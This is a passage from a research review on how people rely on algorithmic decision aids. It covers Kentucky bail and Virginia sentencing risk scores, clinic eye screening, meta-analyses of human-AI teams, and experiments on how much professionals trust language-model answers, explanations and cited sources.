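American courts used risk scores for longer and on many more people. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) describes the version in use around 2011, a checklist that a court officer filled in before a judge decided on bail, usually in a few minutes. A defendant got seven points for having another case pending, two for having no verified local address and two for earlier misdemeanour convictions. A defendant with all three scored 11, which counted as moderate risk. Three more points, for example for a past conviction for escaping custody, would have brought the total to 14, the start of the high-risk range.

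Judges could ignore the score until June 2011, when a new law required them to consider it. The law also made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could still demand money but had to give a reason.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, The Intercept (2020) reported. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, less than five years later. Stevenson said that "judges were going back to their prior ways."

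The effect on release was smaller still. *Roadblock to Reform*, a brief from the American Constitution Society, a progressive lawyers' organisation, reports that the release rate among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four points. Some defendants who no longer had to pay would presumably have paid and been released anyway.

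Judges already had the scores before 2011, so they were responding in part to something other than new information. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. After the law, judges got a recommendation of leniency for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but none for high-risk defendants. She compared the change in the two groups:

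effect of the recommendation = change in lenient bail at low and moderate risk − change in lenient bail at high risk

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general mood for reform. The recommendation raised the share of lenient decisions by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%. The relative effect was also about 50% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. These estimates cover only the two years to 2013, before most of the fading Stevenson measured.

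Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from some of the blame for a bad release. A judge who releases someone who then commits a violent crime can expect public blame, but a judge who followed a recommendation shares it with the legislature that made the rule. In her model, the recommendation would have had no effect if judges had cared only about accurate predictions, because the predictions had not changed. The results fit this explanation, but she did not observe judges' motives directly.

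Black defendants benefited less than white defendants. In the 2019 study, of 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges, judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for white ones at the same risk level. Differences in charges and criminal histories explained little of the gap that opened after the law. For low-risk defendants, the gap came mostly from differences between judges, because those in whiter counties adopted the default more readily. For moderate-risk defendants, a gap remained even when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month. That would fit Green and Chen's laboratory finding that participants weighed the same score more heavily against Black defendants. In the 2024 paper, however, Albright traces the unequal benefit mainly to differences between judges and suggests that recommendations give less political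 cover in more racially mixed places.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia adopted risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation to divert the person from prison or jail. For sex offenders, a high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured the effect by comparing people who scored just above and just below a cutoff, the same method Fogliato and colleagues used to study the red triangles on dogs' X-rays.

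Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were 34% longer. So judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion.

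Stevenson and Doleac estimated the effect of the whole policy by comparing offenders who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after its adoption. Among nonviolent offenders, judges had shifted prison and jail time from people with low scores to people with high scores without changing the total. If the scores had helped judges identify the more dangerous people, reoffending should have fallen, but the researchers found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, which suggests that they had not found them useful.

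One reason is that judges had goals other than minimizing reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so being young raises the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | What happened | If judges had always complied |
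| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of prison or jail | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Counting these departures as underreliance would be misleading. The judges may have believed the prediction and still thought it wrong to lock up a 20-year-old because of it. Stevenson and Doleac add that earlier researchers may have overestimated how often judges mispredict, since some apparent errors were acts of leniency.

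They tested two other explanations for the disappointing result. One was that prison made people more likely to reoffend, cancelling the benefit of incarcerating the riskiest defendants, but people whom judges incarcerated reoffended less for up to seven years after sentencing. The other was that the tool predicted reoffending poorly. Even a better instrument that the researchers built explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although both tools could sort many defendants into higher and lower risk. Nobody knows how much of that sorting judges could already do without a tool.

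Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

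The results for sex offenders support the idea that scores protect judges. The policy allowed sentences for this group only to be lengthened, yet they became shorter on average. In interviews, many judges mentioned that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for them than jailing someone who would not have reoffended. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have made it safer for a judge to be lenient, but also that the scores may have led judges to see sex offenders as less dangerous.

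### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A decision aid can fail before anyone has to decide whether to trust it, as happened in clinics in Thailand. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses there photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. They normally sent the photographs to a specialist and could wait up to ten weeks for an answer. Google Health had developed a system that graded such photographs about as accurately as specialists and could in principle return a result within minutes.

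*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is based on observations of and interviews with staff at 11 clinics that used the system. The developers had set the system to refuse any image too poor to grade safely. In the first six months it refused 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Most clinics had no room that staff could darken properly, so the photographs were often worse than those in the system's tests. When the system refused an image, the nurse had to refer the patient to a specialist elsewhere, even if the nurse saw nothing wrong with the eye.

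The system needed an internet connection to upload each image. When the connection failed for two hours at one clinic, staff screened 100 patients instead of the 200 they had expected. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part in the study because a referral could mean an expensive trip to a distant hospital.

These nurses had little chance to rely too much or too little on the system's grades, because their usual difficulty was getting a grade. An experiment that gave the same nurses clean images and instant grades would have measured their reliance but missed the reason the system went unused.

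### Laboratory and field

The table shows the share of cases in which professionals took the action each tool recommended. The court figures are for the median judge and come from the American Constitution Society (2018).

| Tool | Recommended action | How often people took it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kentucky bail score, low or moderate risk | Release without money bail | 37% |
| Virginia sentencing score, low risk | Diversion from prison or jail | About 40% |
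| Allegheny hotline score, placement score of 18 or more | Investigate | 66% |

In the laboratory, both Lai and Tan's heatmap group and Gaube's radiologists followed about 80% of the advice. Comparing this figure with rates in the field can mislead, because a hotel-review label gives exactly the judgement the participant has to make, while a bail score covers only part of what a judge must weigh. De-Arteaga and colleagues make the same point about the hotline, where nobody expected workers to follow every score because they also had to consider the call, recent investigations and the county's resources.

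The contrast between field and laboratory is weaker still for wrong advice. Hotline workers investigated 57% of the wrongly marked calls, and Gaube's radiologists accepted half of the wrong diagnoses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because workers would have investigated some of those calls without the label, but they don't support the idea that people in the field are much harder to mislead. Laboratory participants also sometimes ignored advice, as Fogliato's veterinary radiologists did after committing to an answer. Field workers differ more clearly from laboratory participants in how often they reject advice that may well have been right.

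The best-supported explanation for sensible overrides is that people had information the tool lacked. Hotline workers had information from the call and the correct records, and the families they chose despite a low score often needed services. Such information explains less about overrides in court, where Albright found that charges and criminal history did not account for the racial gap.

Judges' fear of blame for a release that goes wrong makes them reject lenient advice, but an official recommendation can also protect them when they follow it. Albright's comparison is the strongest evidence for this protective effect because only the recommendation changed. In interviews for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), judges in four large American criminal courts described citing scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify harsher conditions, under pressure from heavy caseloads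 and public scrutiny. A judge who cites the score only when it supports a decision already made is not relying on it, although court records would show agreement.

Experiments on algorithm aversion found that people abandon a tool after seeing it fail, but there is less field evidence for this. The decline in Kentucky and Virginia fits that account, but none of these researchers measured which errors judges had seen. Judges also hear about defendants who were rated low risk and reoffended, but never learn that a jailed defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learned only from experience would therefore come to think lenient recommendations less reliable than they are. Unfamiliarity may also matter. Albright quotes a Kentucky judge who complained of deferring to a "mathematical model that I don't really understand".

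There is broad evidence, mostly from interviews and observation, that decision aids fit poorly with the work. The Thai clinics are the clearest example. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) describes American child welfare workers frustrated by pressure to use tools that helped them little. Only one study in that review had asked such workers what they needed. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, traces overrides by pretrial officers to personal, professional and organisational circumstances. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Virginia varied so much in their use of scores that the average is a poor guide to any one courtroom. A survey found judges there divided over whether scores belonged in sentencing at all.

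Most laboratory experiments leave these influences out. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) similarly criticizes researchers for mostly testing isolated decisions in laboratories or on crowdwork platforms, where participants have no caseload or supervisor. Outside information is the easiest of these influences to add. Agarwal and colleagues did so by giving some radiologists the patient's clinical history.

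## Reviews, pooled results and doubts about the methods

In some experiments decision aids help people, and in others they do harm. Researchers use meta-analysis to try to settle such disagreements by converting the results of many experiments to a common scale and averaging them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) did this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* to find out whether a person and a system together do better than either alone.

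The review covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people did alone, how well the system did alone, and how well the two did together. It left out experiments that compared the two together only with the unaided person. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, which produced 370 comparisons because many researchers tested several screens or measured performance in several ways.

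### A common unit for different experiments

The experiments measured accuracy, error, quality and other things, so Vaccaro and colleagues expressed every result as Hedges' g:

g = correction × (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely participants' scores spread around their average. The correction, a number slightly below 1, offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate the difference. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points lower than the comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

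These labels can mislead because the spread of scores depends partly on how many cases each participant judges. If all participants are equally able and right 75% of the time, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 9.7 points over 20 cases and 6.1 points over 50. A five-point gain would then be a medium effect (0.52) in the 20-case experiment and a large one (0.82) in the 50-case experiment, although the aid helped equally in both. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some of their studies estimated accuracy from 15 images and others from as many as 500, and that their model does not account for this.

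### The pair against its stronger member

On average, a person and system working together did better than the person alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). This matches the seven earlier tasks that Bansal and colleagues had tabulated, in which the pair always scored between the person and the system.

| Comparisons | Number | Pair against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
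| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| System stronger than person | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Person stronger than system | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall average describes few of the experiments well. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The biggest difference they found depended on whether the person or the system was more accurate alone. When the person was, the pair did better on average than either did alone. When the system was, the pair did much worse than the system alone.

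Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. They point to an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong that kept the interface and the system's accuracy (73%) the same across several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the system. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the system.

But the same pattern can appear even if people's judgment of the advice never changes. Suppose someone adopts the system's answer in 40% of cases where only the system is right and 20% of cases where only they are right. The table applies these rates to 40 disagreements.

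| | Person stronger | System stronger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the person is right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the system is right | 15 | 25 |
| Right after seeing the advice | 20 + 6 = 26 | 12 + 10 = 22 |
| Right by always following the stronger partner | 25 | 25 |
| Gain or loss | +1 | −3 |

This person mostly keeps their first answer, as people did in the advice experiments. That habit does little harm when they are more accurate than the system and a lot when the system is more accurate. It can't explain everything, though. On the bird photographs, people must have corrected at least nine of the 19 errors per 100 they would have made alone, but at the 40% rate in the table they would have corrected fewer than eight. Skill and habit probably both play a part, and an analysis of final scores can't show how much each one contributes.

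Explanations and confidence scores, which most of the field had studied, made no detectable difference. The pair fell short by 0.25 in comparisons with an explanation and 0.21 in those without. The shortfall was 0.12 with a confidence score and 0.29 without one, but this difference was not significant either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to both features. Their comparison is crude, however, because it sets some experiments against others that used different tasks. If explanations helped people with hard mazes but harmed their performance on law school questions, the two effects would cancel out.

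A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues supports the same conclusion more directly. People did better when they saw a system's prediction with an explanation than when they worked alone, but not detectably better than when they saw only the prediction.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Vaccaro and colleagues counted a task as a decision if people chose from a set of options or gave a number, and as creation if they produced an open-ended answer such as a text or an image. The result for creation tasks was positive but not significantly different from zero, since it came from only 34 comparisons. It was still significantly better than the result for decision tasks.

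Redundancy may explain why people and systems combine less well on decisions than on creative work. In most decision experiments, the person and the system each make the whole decision, and the person then picks one of the two answers. Writing a text or making an image has some parts that need ideas and others that are routine, so the person and the system can each do the parts they do better.

Only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and this helped only when the person and the system each did the part they were better at. Hemmer and colleagues built a model that estimated, for each image, whether it or a person was more likely to classify it correctly, and passed the person only the images where the person had the advantage. Together they reached 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for a model alone. In another experiment, a system drafted summaries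 of posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while summaries that people wrote themselves scored 5.8.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative systems, leaving out the simple classifiers and simulated AI of the older studies. Language models did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the authors checked this work on only 30 papers at each stage. The results cover 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the first set. People working with a system again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few researchers had measured how the system did by itself.

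### Tasks that came with a dataset

In two thirds of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis, the system performed better than the person, partly because of the tasks researchers chose. Lai and colleagues surveyed more than 80 papers and found that the choice of task often depended on which datasets were available. The COMPAS records made predicting recidivism a standard task, and a public dataset made predicting income another. Hiring received little attention, despite public debate about harmful hiring algorithms, because researchers had no suitable data. Papers often gave no reason for their choice of task and did not discuss how it limited their results.

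Lai and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks, a difference that matters for all of these results. In emulation tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a horse, human judgment determines the right answer, and a model learns to copy that judgment. In discovery tasks, the right answer depends on events outside anyone's judgment, such as whether police rearrest a defendant or whether a paid writer invented a hotel review. A model can find patterns in these tasks that people have missed.

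Human performance is the upper limit in an emulation task, so an aid mostly catches slips, and a gain may only mean that crowd workers weren't paying attention. In a discovery task, people may do no better than chance, as Lai and Tan found with hotel reviews, and they have little basis for deciding whether a surprising pattern is real or a quirk of the data.

Most of the studies in the survey used discovery tasks, because people need help with them. The system also tends to be stronger at these tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that when the system is stronger, the pair does worse than the system alone. The negative average is therefore partly a result of which tasks the field chose to study. It doesn't measure how often a person and a system would complement each other across the decisions that people actually make.

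Medical tasks do not fit neatly into either emulation or discovery. Lai and colleagues count reading a test result against an existing standard as emulation, and choosing the best treatment for a cancer as discovery. But even when the illness is a fact about the patient, a study may take its correct answers from human opinion, as in Agarwal's chest X-ray study and Jacobs's antidepressant study.

Lai and colleagues also found that researchers seldom recruited experts, although many of the tasks required expertise. More papers used simple models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, than deep neural networks. Simple models are easier to train and explain, and they can perform as well as deep networks when each case has only a few attributes. Eleven papers used simulated AI.

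Some of the pooled results are hard to interpret because the type of model is confounded with the type of task. Vaccaro and colleagues found a large shortfall with simple models (−0.59) and almost none with deep networks (−0.02). They also found a shortfall of 1.08 on tasks with numerical data and none on tasks with images (0.07). Deep networks usually handle images and simple models usually handle tables of figures, which people don't read as well. We can't tell from these results whether deep networks make better partners or whether the type of data made the difference.

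### What the reviews of overreliance found

Other reviewers asked a narrower question, when and why people follow wrong advice, and summarised the evidence without pooling it. *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a technical report for Microsoft aimed at designers, reviews about 60 papers from several research areas and covers how overreliance happens, how to measure it, what it leads to and how to reduce it. Policymakers were calling for human oversight of AI, which makes users the last check on its failures, and users who rely on it too much are less likely to catch them.

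*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) included only quantitative experiments published in peer-reviewed journals from January 2015 to April 2025. This left 35 studies with 19,774 participants, and 11 of the studies were in healthcare. Excluding conference papers removed much of the research in human-computer interaction, including the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues and the review and law school experiments by Bansal and colleagues. Lai and colleagues had searched mainly conference proceedings, so the two systematic reviews drew on largely different evidence to answer closely related questions.

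Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias. The studies they cite show that experience helps, but not that it is enough. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest figures.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
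| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still less than half the time. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read electrocardiograms, some of which came with an incorrect automated diagnosis. With an incorrect diagnosis, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from about 86% to 27% among the others.

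Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background knowledge of AI relied on it most, those with almost none tended to avoid it, and those with a lot were the most balanced. Romeo and Conti compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with modest knowledge overestimate how much they know.

Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, participants decided whether to renew teachers' contracts. They did not defer to the algorithm in general, but they were more willing to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding rather than a Dutch-sounding name, which matched a stereotype. Counting only how often people accepted wrong advice could have made this behaviour look like trust in machines.

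Romeo and Conti conclude, much as the meta-analyses do, that explanations can make users more accepting of a system but often don't make their decisions more accurate. Some of their evidence is weak. For example, they cite Jacobs and colleagues for the claim that simplistic explanations make people most vulnerable to wrong advice, but the margins of error in that experiment overlapped widely.

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, most of them published from 2023 to 2025, which they chose from 729 search results. They recorded positive effects on appropriate reliance in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. These counts don't show how often remedies worked, because they cover more than remedies. The positive effects include those of cognitive forcing and second opinions, which designers can add to a screen, while the negative ones include the effect of task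 difficulty, which is not a proposed remedy. One study is counted as both positive, for the effort people put in, and negative, for the difficulty of the task.

Twenty of the 22 studies used novices and seven used simulated AI, so the habits Lai and colleagues described in 2021 have continued. About half of the papers list the use of laypeople, or of tasks outside participants' expertise, as a limitation. Thirteen studies measured overreliance and eight measured underreliance. If researchers measure only overreliance, any change that makes people reject more advice will look like a success, even if people reject as much correct advice as incorrect advice.

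### When is following wrong advice a bias?

The word "bias" implies that a person departed from some better way of deciding. In the 2024 paper *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline argue that researchers can claim this only if they gave participants the information that a perfectly rational person would need to find the best answer. They examined recent experiments on AI-assisted decisions that claimed to show biased behaviour, and only a minority met this condition in even one version.

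Hullman and Hartline also helped to develop the measure by Guo and colleagues that separates relying too much from relying in the wrong cases. That paper sets out what defines a decision task: the facts the score depends on, the process that produces the cases and the advice, the available choices, the information on the screen and the scoring rule. Participants have to guess any of these they don't know, and sensible people may guess differently.

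The most common gap is the accuracy of the system. Take a task with two possible answers, in which the person and the system disagree and their errors are independent:

odds that the system is right = [a / (1 − a)] × [(1 − c) / c]

Whether a person should switch to a model's answer depends on the model's accuracy as well as the person's own chance of being right. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, the model was right on 86% of reviews in testing but on only half of those shown to participants. Suppose a participant is 70% sure of an answer and the model disagrees. If the model's accuracy is 86%, the probability that it is right is 72%, and the participant should switch. If its accuracy is 50%, the probability is 30%, and the participant should not switch. Participants knew neither accuracy figure, so one who assumed that a published system must be fairly good, and switched,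 would have made a reasonable decision that counts as overreliance whenever the model was wrong.

Jacobs and colleagues made it even harder to guess a model's accuracy by attributing each antidepressant recommendation to a different model, so clinicians couldn't apply what they learned about one to the next. Lai and Tan told some participants that their model was 87% accurate. Those participants had a better basis for deciding whether to trust it, so their rejections of correct labels are much stronger evidence of a mistake.

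The missing information also affects the choice of remedy. Guo and colleagues point out that people may follow wrong advice because nobody told them how accurate the system is, or because they know its accuracy but don't make the effort to apply it to the case in front of them. If an experiment withholds the accuracy, researchers can't tell which explanation is right, and they may blame laziness for a high rate of overreliance that was caused by incomplete instructions.

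Withholding a system's accuracy from participants can still be the more realistic choice when an experiment aims to predict how many wrong labels people will accept. Many real users don't know how accurate their system is either, and an experiment that tells participants everything may describe a situation that never occurs at work. The counts of overreliance in the older experiments are therefore still useful as descriptions of what people did, but explanations such as automation bias or a reluctance to think need evidence that most of the experiments did not collect. Outside the laboratory, even full information would not be enough to support these explanations, because people may want something other than the most accurate prediction, as in Virginia's courts.

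### Small samples and unpublished results

Many of the experiments were also too small for the effects they were looking for. When each participant sees only one version of the screen, the usual rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference is:

people needed in each group = 2 × (2.8 / g)²

Reliably detecting a difference (g) of 0.23, the average shortfall in the 2024 analysis, takes about 296 people per group. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had an average of 309 participants each, which is enough to detect a g of about 0.32 with two groups, but many experiments had four groups or more. Groups of nine, as in Zhang and colleagues' income study, can reliably detect only a g of about 1.3 or more, far above the conventional mark for a large effect. Designs in which everyone tries every version need fewer people.

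Small samples also exaggerate the effects that reach significance. With 50 people per group, a measured difference has to be about 0.39 to be significant, so if the true difference is 0.23, every significant estimate will be at least 70% too large.

If journals prefer significant results, the published average is too high. A common test is to check whether smaller, less precise experiments report larger effects than bigger ones. Vaccaro and colleagues found that pattern in how much better people did with an aid than alone, and found it again in the 2026 data. The estimate of 0.64 is therefore probably too high. However, the pattern can have other causes, and a standard method for estimating the number of missing studies gave an estimate of zero for the 2026 data.

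They found no such pattern in the comparison with the better of person and system alone. They add that publication bias would most likely favour experiments in which the pair did well, so it can't explain why the pair did badly. That assumption is questionable because disappointing results are also publishable in this field, where the best-known papers report that people followed wrong advice or that explanations failed to help.

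## Experiments that repeat the older designs with language models

A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes its answer in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed set of labels. It usually gives reasons unprompted, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. But when a question has only one correct answer, researchers can still score the person and the model separately, so the older measures of reliance apply. Several groups have used such questions to repeat the older designs.

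### Doctors with a model that cites its sources

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used the sequential protocol with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. Their system, CORA, searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. A language model then answers from those passages and lists the ones it used.

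Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own answer. All of CORA's wrong answers were its own mistakes, not errors planted by the researchers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% before the advice to 82.6% after it. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 64.3% and relative self-reliance (RSR) was 64.6%. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows where these figures come from.

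| Before the advice | Decisions | Right at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 |

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer. Physicians with CORA did better than physicians alone and worse than CORA alone, as in most of the older experiments.

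The physicians were much better at telling right advice from wrong than the crowd workers in Schemmer and colleagues' earlier hotel-review experiment. They switched to CORA's answer in 64% of the cases where only CORA was right, and gave up their own answer in 35% of the cases where only they were right. The crowd workers who saw only a label switched at almost the same rate in both situations (30% and 28%). The comparison is loose, because the physicians knew the subject and had passages to read.

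Rejecting correct advice led the physicians to more wrong answers than wrong advice did, although Chanda and colleagues stress the danger of wrong advice. The physicians gave 61 wrong answers after rejecting correct advice from CORA, and 17 after giving up a correct answer when CORA was wrong. In six other cases, a physician gave up a correct answer that CORA had also given.

No group answered twice without advice, and none used a textbook, so the experiment can't separate the effect of CORA from that of a second look. A second look seems to have done little by itself, because when a physician's first answer and the system's answer were both wrong, the physician never reached the right answer on the second attempt, even with the passages available.

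### Reasons written by the model

The older feature weights were meant to show how a model reached its answer. A language model's explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, but may not describe how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations of this kind help people.

Researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and people submitted the wrong answer in nine of those. The researchers then asked the participants to repeat the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why it might be wrong. People submitted the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. The sample is small, but the results give little support to the idea that users can protect themselves from wrong answers by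 questioning the model further.

The main experiment had 308 online participants. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional model called Theta also answered each question and was right half the time. The researchers had ChatGPT write a fluent explanation for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. Participants saw Theta's answer alone, with an explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

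| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Even without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This is probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that more than half of a pilot group got wrong, so people often already believed Theta's wrong answer. Nobody in the main experiment worked without Theta, so the 78.2% does not measure overreliance. The differences between the rows are more informative, because each participant saw every version and the researchers assigned questions to versions at random.

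Explanations raised agreement with Theta, a language model, by 11 points when it was right and by about five when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with beer reviews and law school questions, so this finding carries over to language models. People seem to have been warier of answers without explanations, as 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave none.

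Kim and colleagues describe a smaller fact-checking study by Si and colleagues (2024), with 16 people in each group. In that study too, explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, even when they were wrong. In both studies, people relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself.

Theta, for example, said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not put them there, so the lower agreement could be partly due to other features of those three questions.

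Still, the result fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people check the answer. A written argument can contradict itself in a way that a layperson would notice, unlike a chart of feature weights. Readers can see that something is wrong by comparing the two population figures, without any outside knowledge. Wrong explanations that are consistent are harder to catch, and these produced the most agreement.

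### Sources and evidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Links combined with an explanation also raised agreement with right answers, but lowered agreement with wrong ones by only about one point. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to the links.

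In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence on the same screen. Their 208 participants judged claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. A language model predicted whether each claim was true and gave its certainty as a percentage, and participants could open two evidence documents with a click. About a third saw no further explanation, another third read why the model had reached its verdict, and the rest read why it was more or less certain.

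This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used the model's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used a right prediction | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used a wrong prediction | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
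| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the model, but people who received them opened less of the evidence. They seem to have read the explanation in place of a document and reached similar decisions. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people can see the evidence. With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

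The low figure for wrong predictions also depends on the options participants had. They could use the prediction or ask for more research, and they never had to say whether the claim was true. Warren and colleagues had asked that question in a pilot, but people read the evidence and ignored the model. Participants lost nothing by asking for more research, whereas people working to a deadline may not have that option. The 35.7% is therefore not comparable with the much higher rates in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people had to choose one of two answers.

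*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints a result from the same experiment, a correlation of 0.425 between trust in the system and following its advice. But Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). All three groups followed the advice about equally often, so these figures are very unlikely to all be right, and the 0.425 is weak evidence that questionnaires predict reliance.

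The physicians' ratings of CORA's passages suggest that evidence can also mislead. The table separates cases where a physician judged that at least one passage supported CORA's answer from cases where none seemed to.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept their own right answer (RSR) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

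Physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a passage seemed to support a wrong one. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verifiable.

The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which passages seemed supportive. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those already partly persuaded by it may have rated the passages more favorably. The ratings would then reflect a change of mind rather than cause it. The researchers asked for ratings of the passages alone, but people may find it hard to judge the passages separately from the answer.

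Scepticism also led physicians to miss right answers. In the 75 disagreements where no passage seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, CORA was right in 50. By resisting CORA in these cases, the physicians kept 23 right answers and missed 33.

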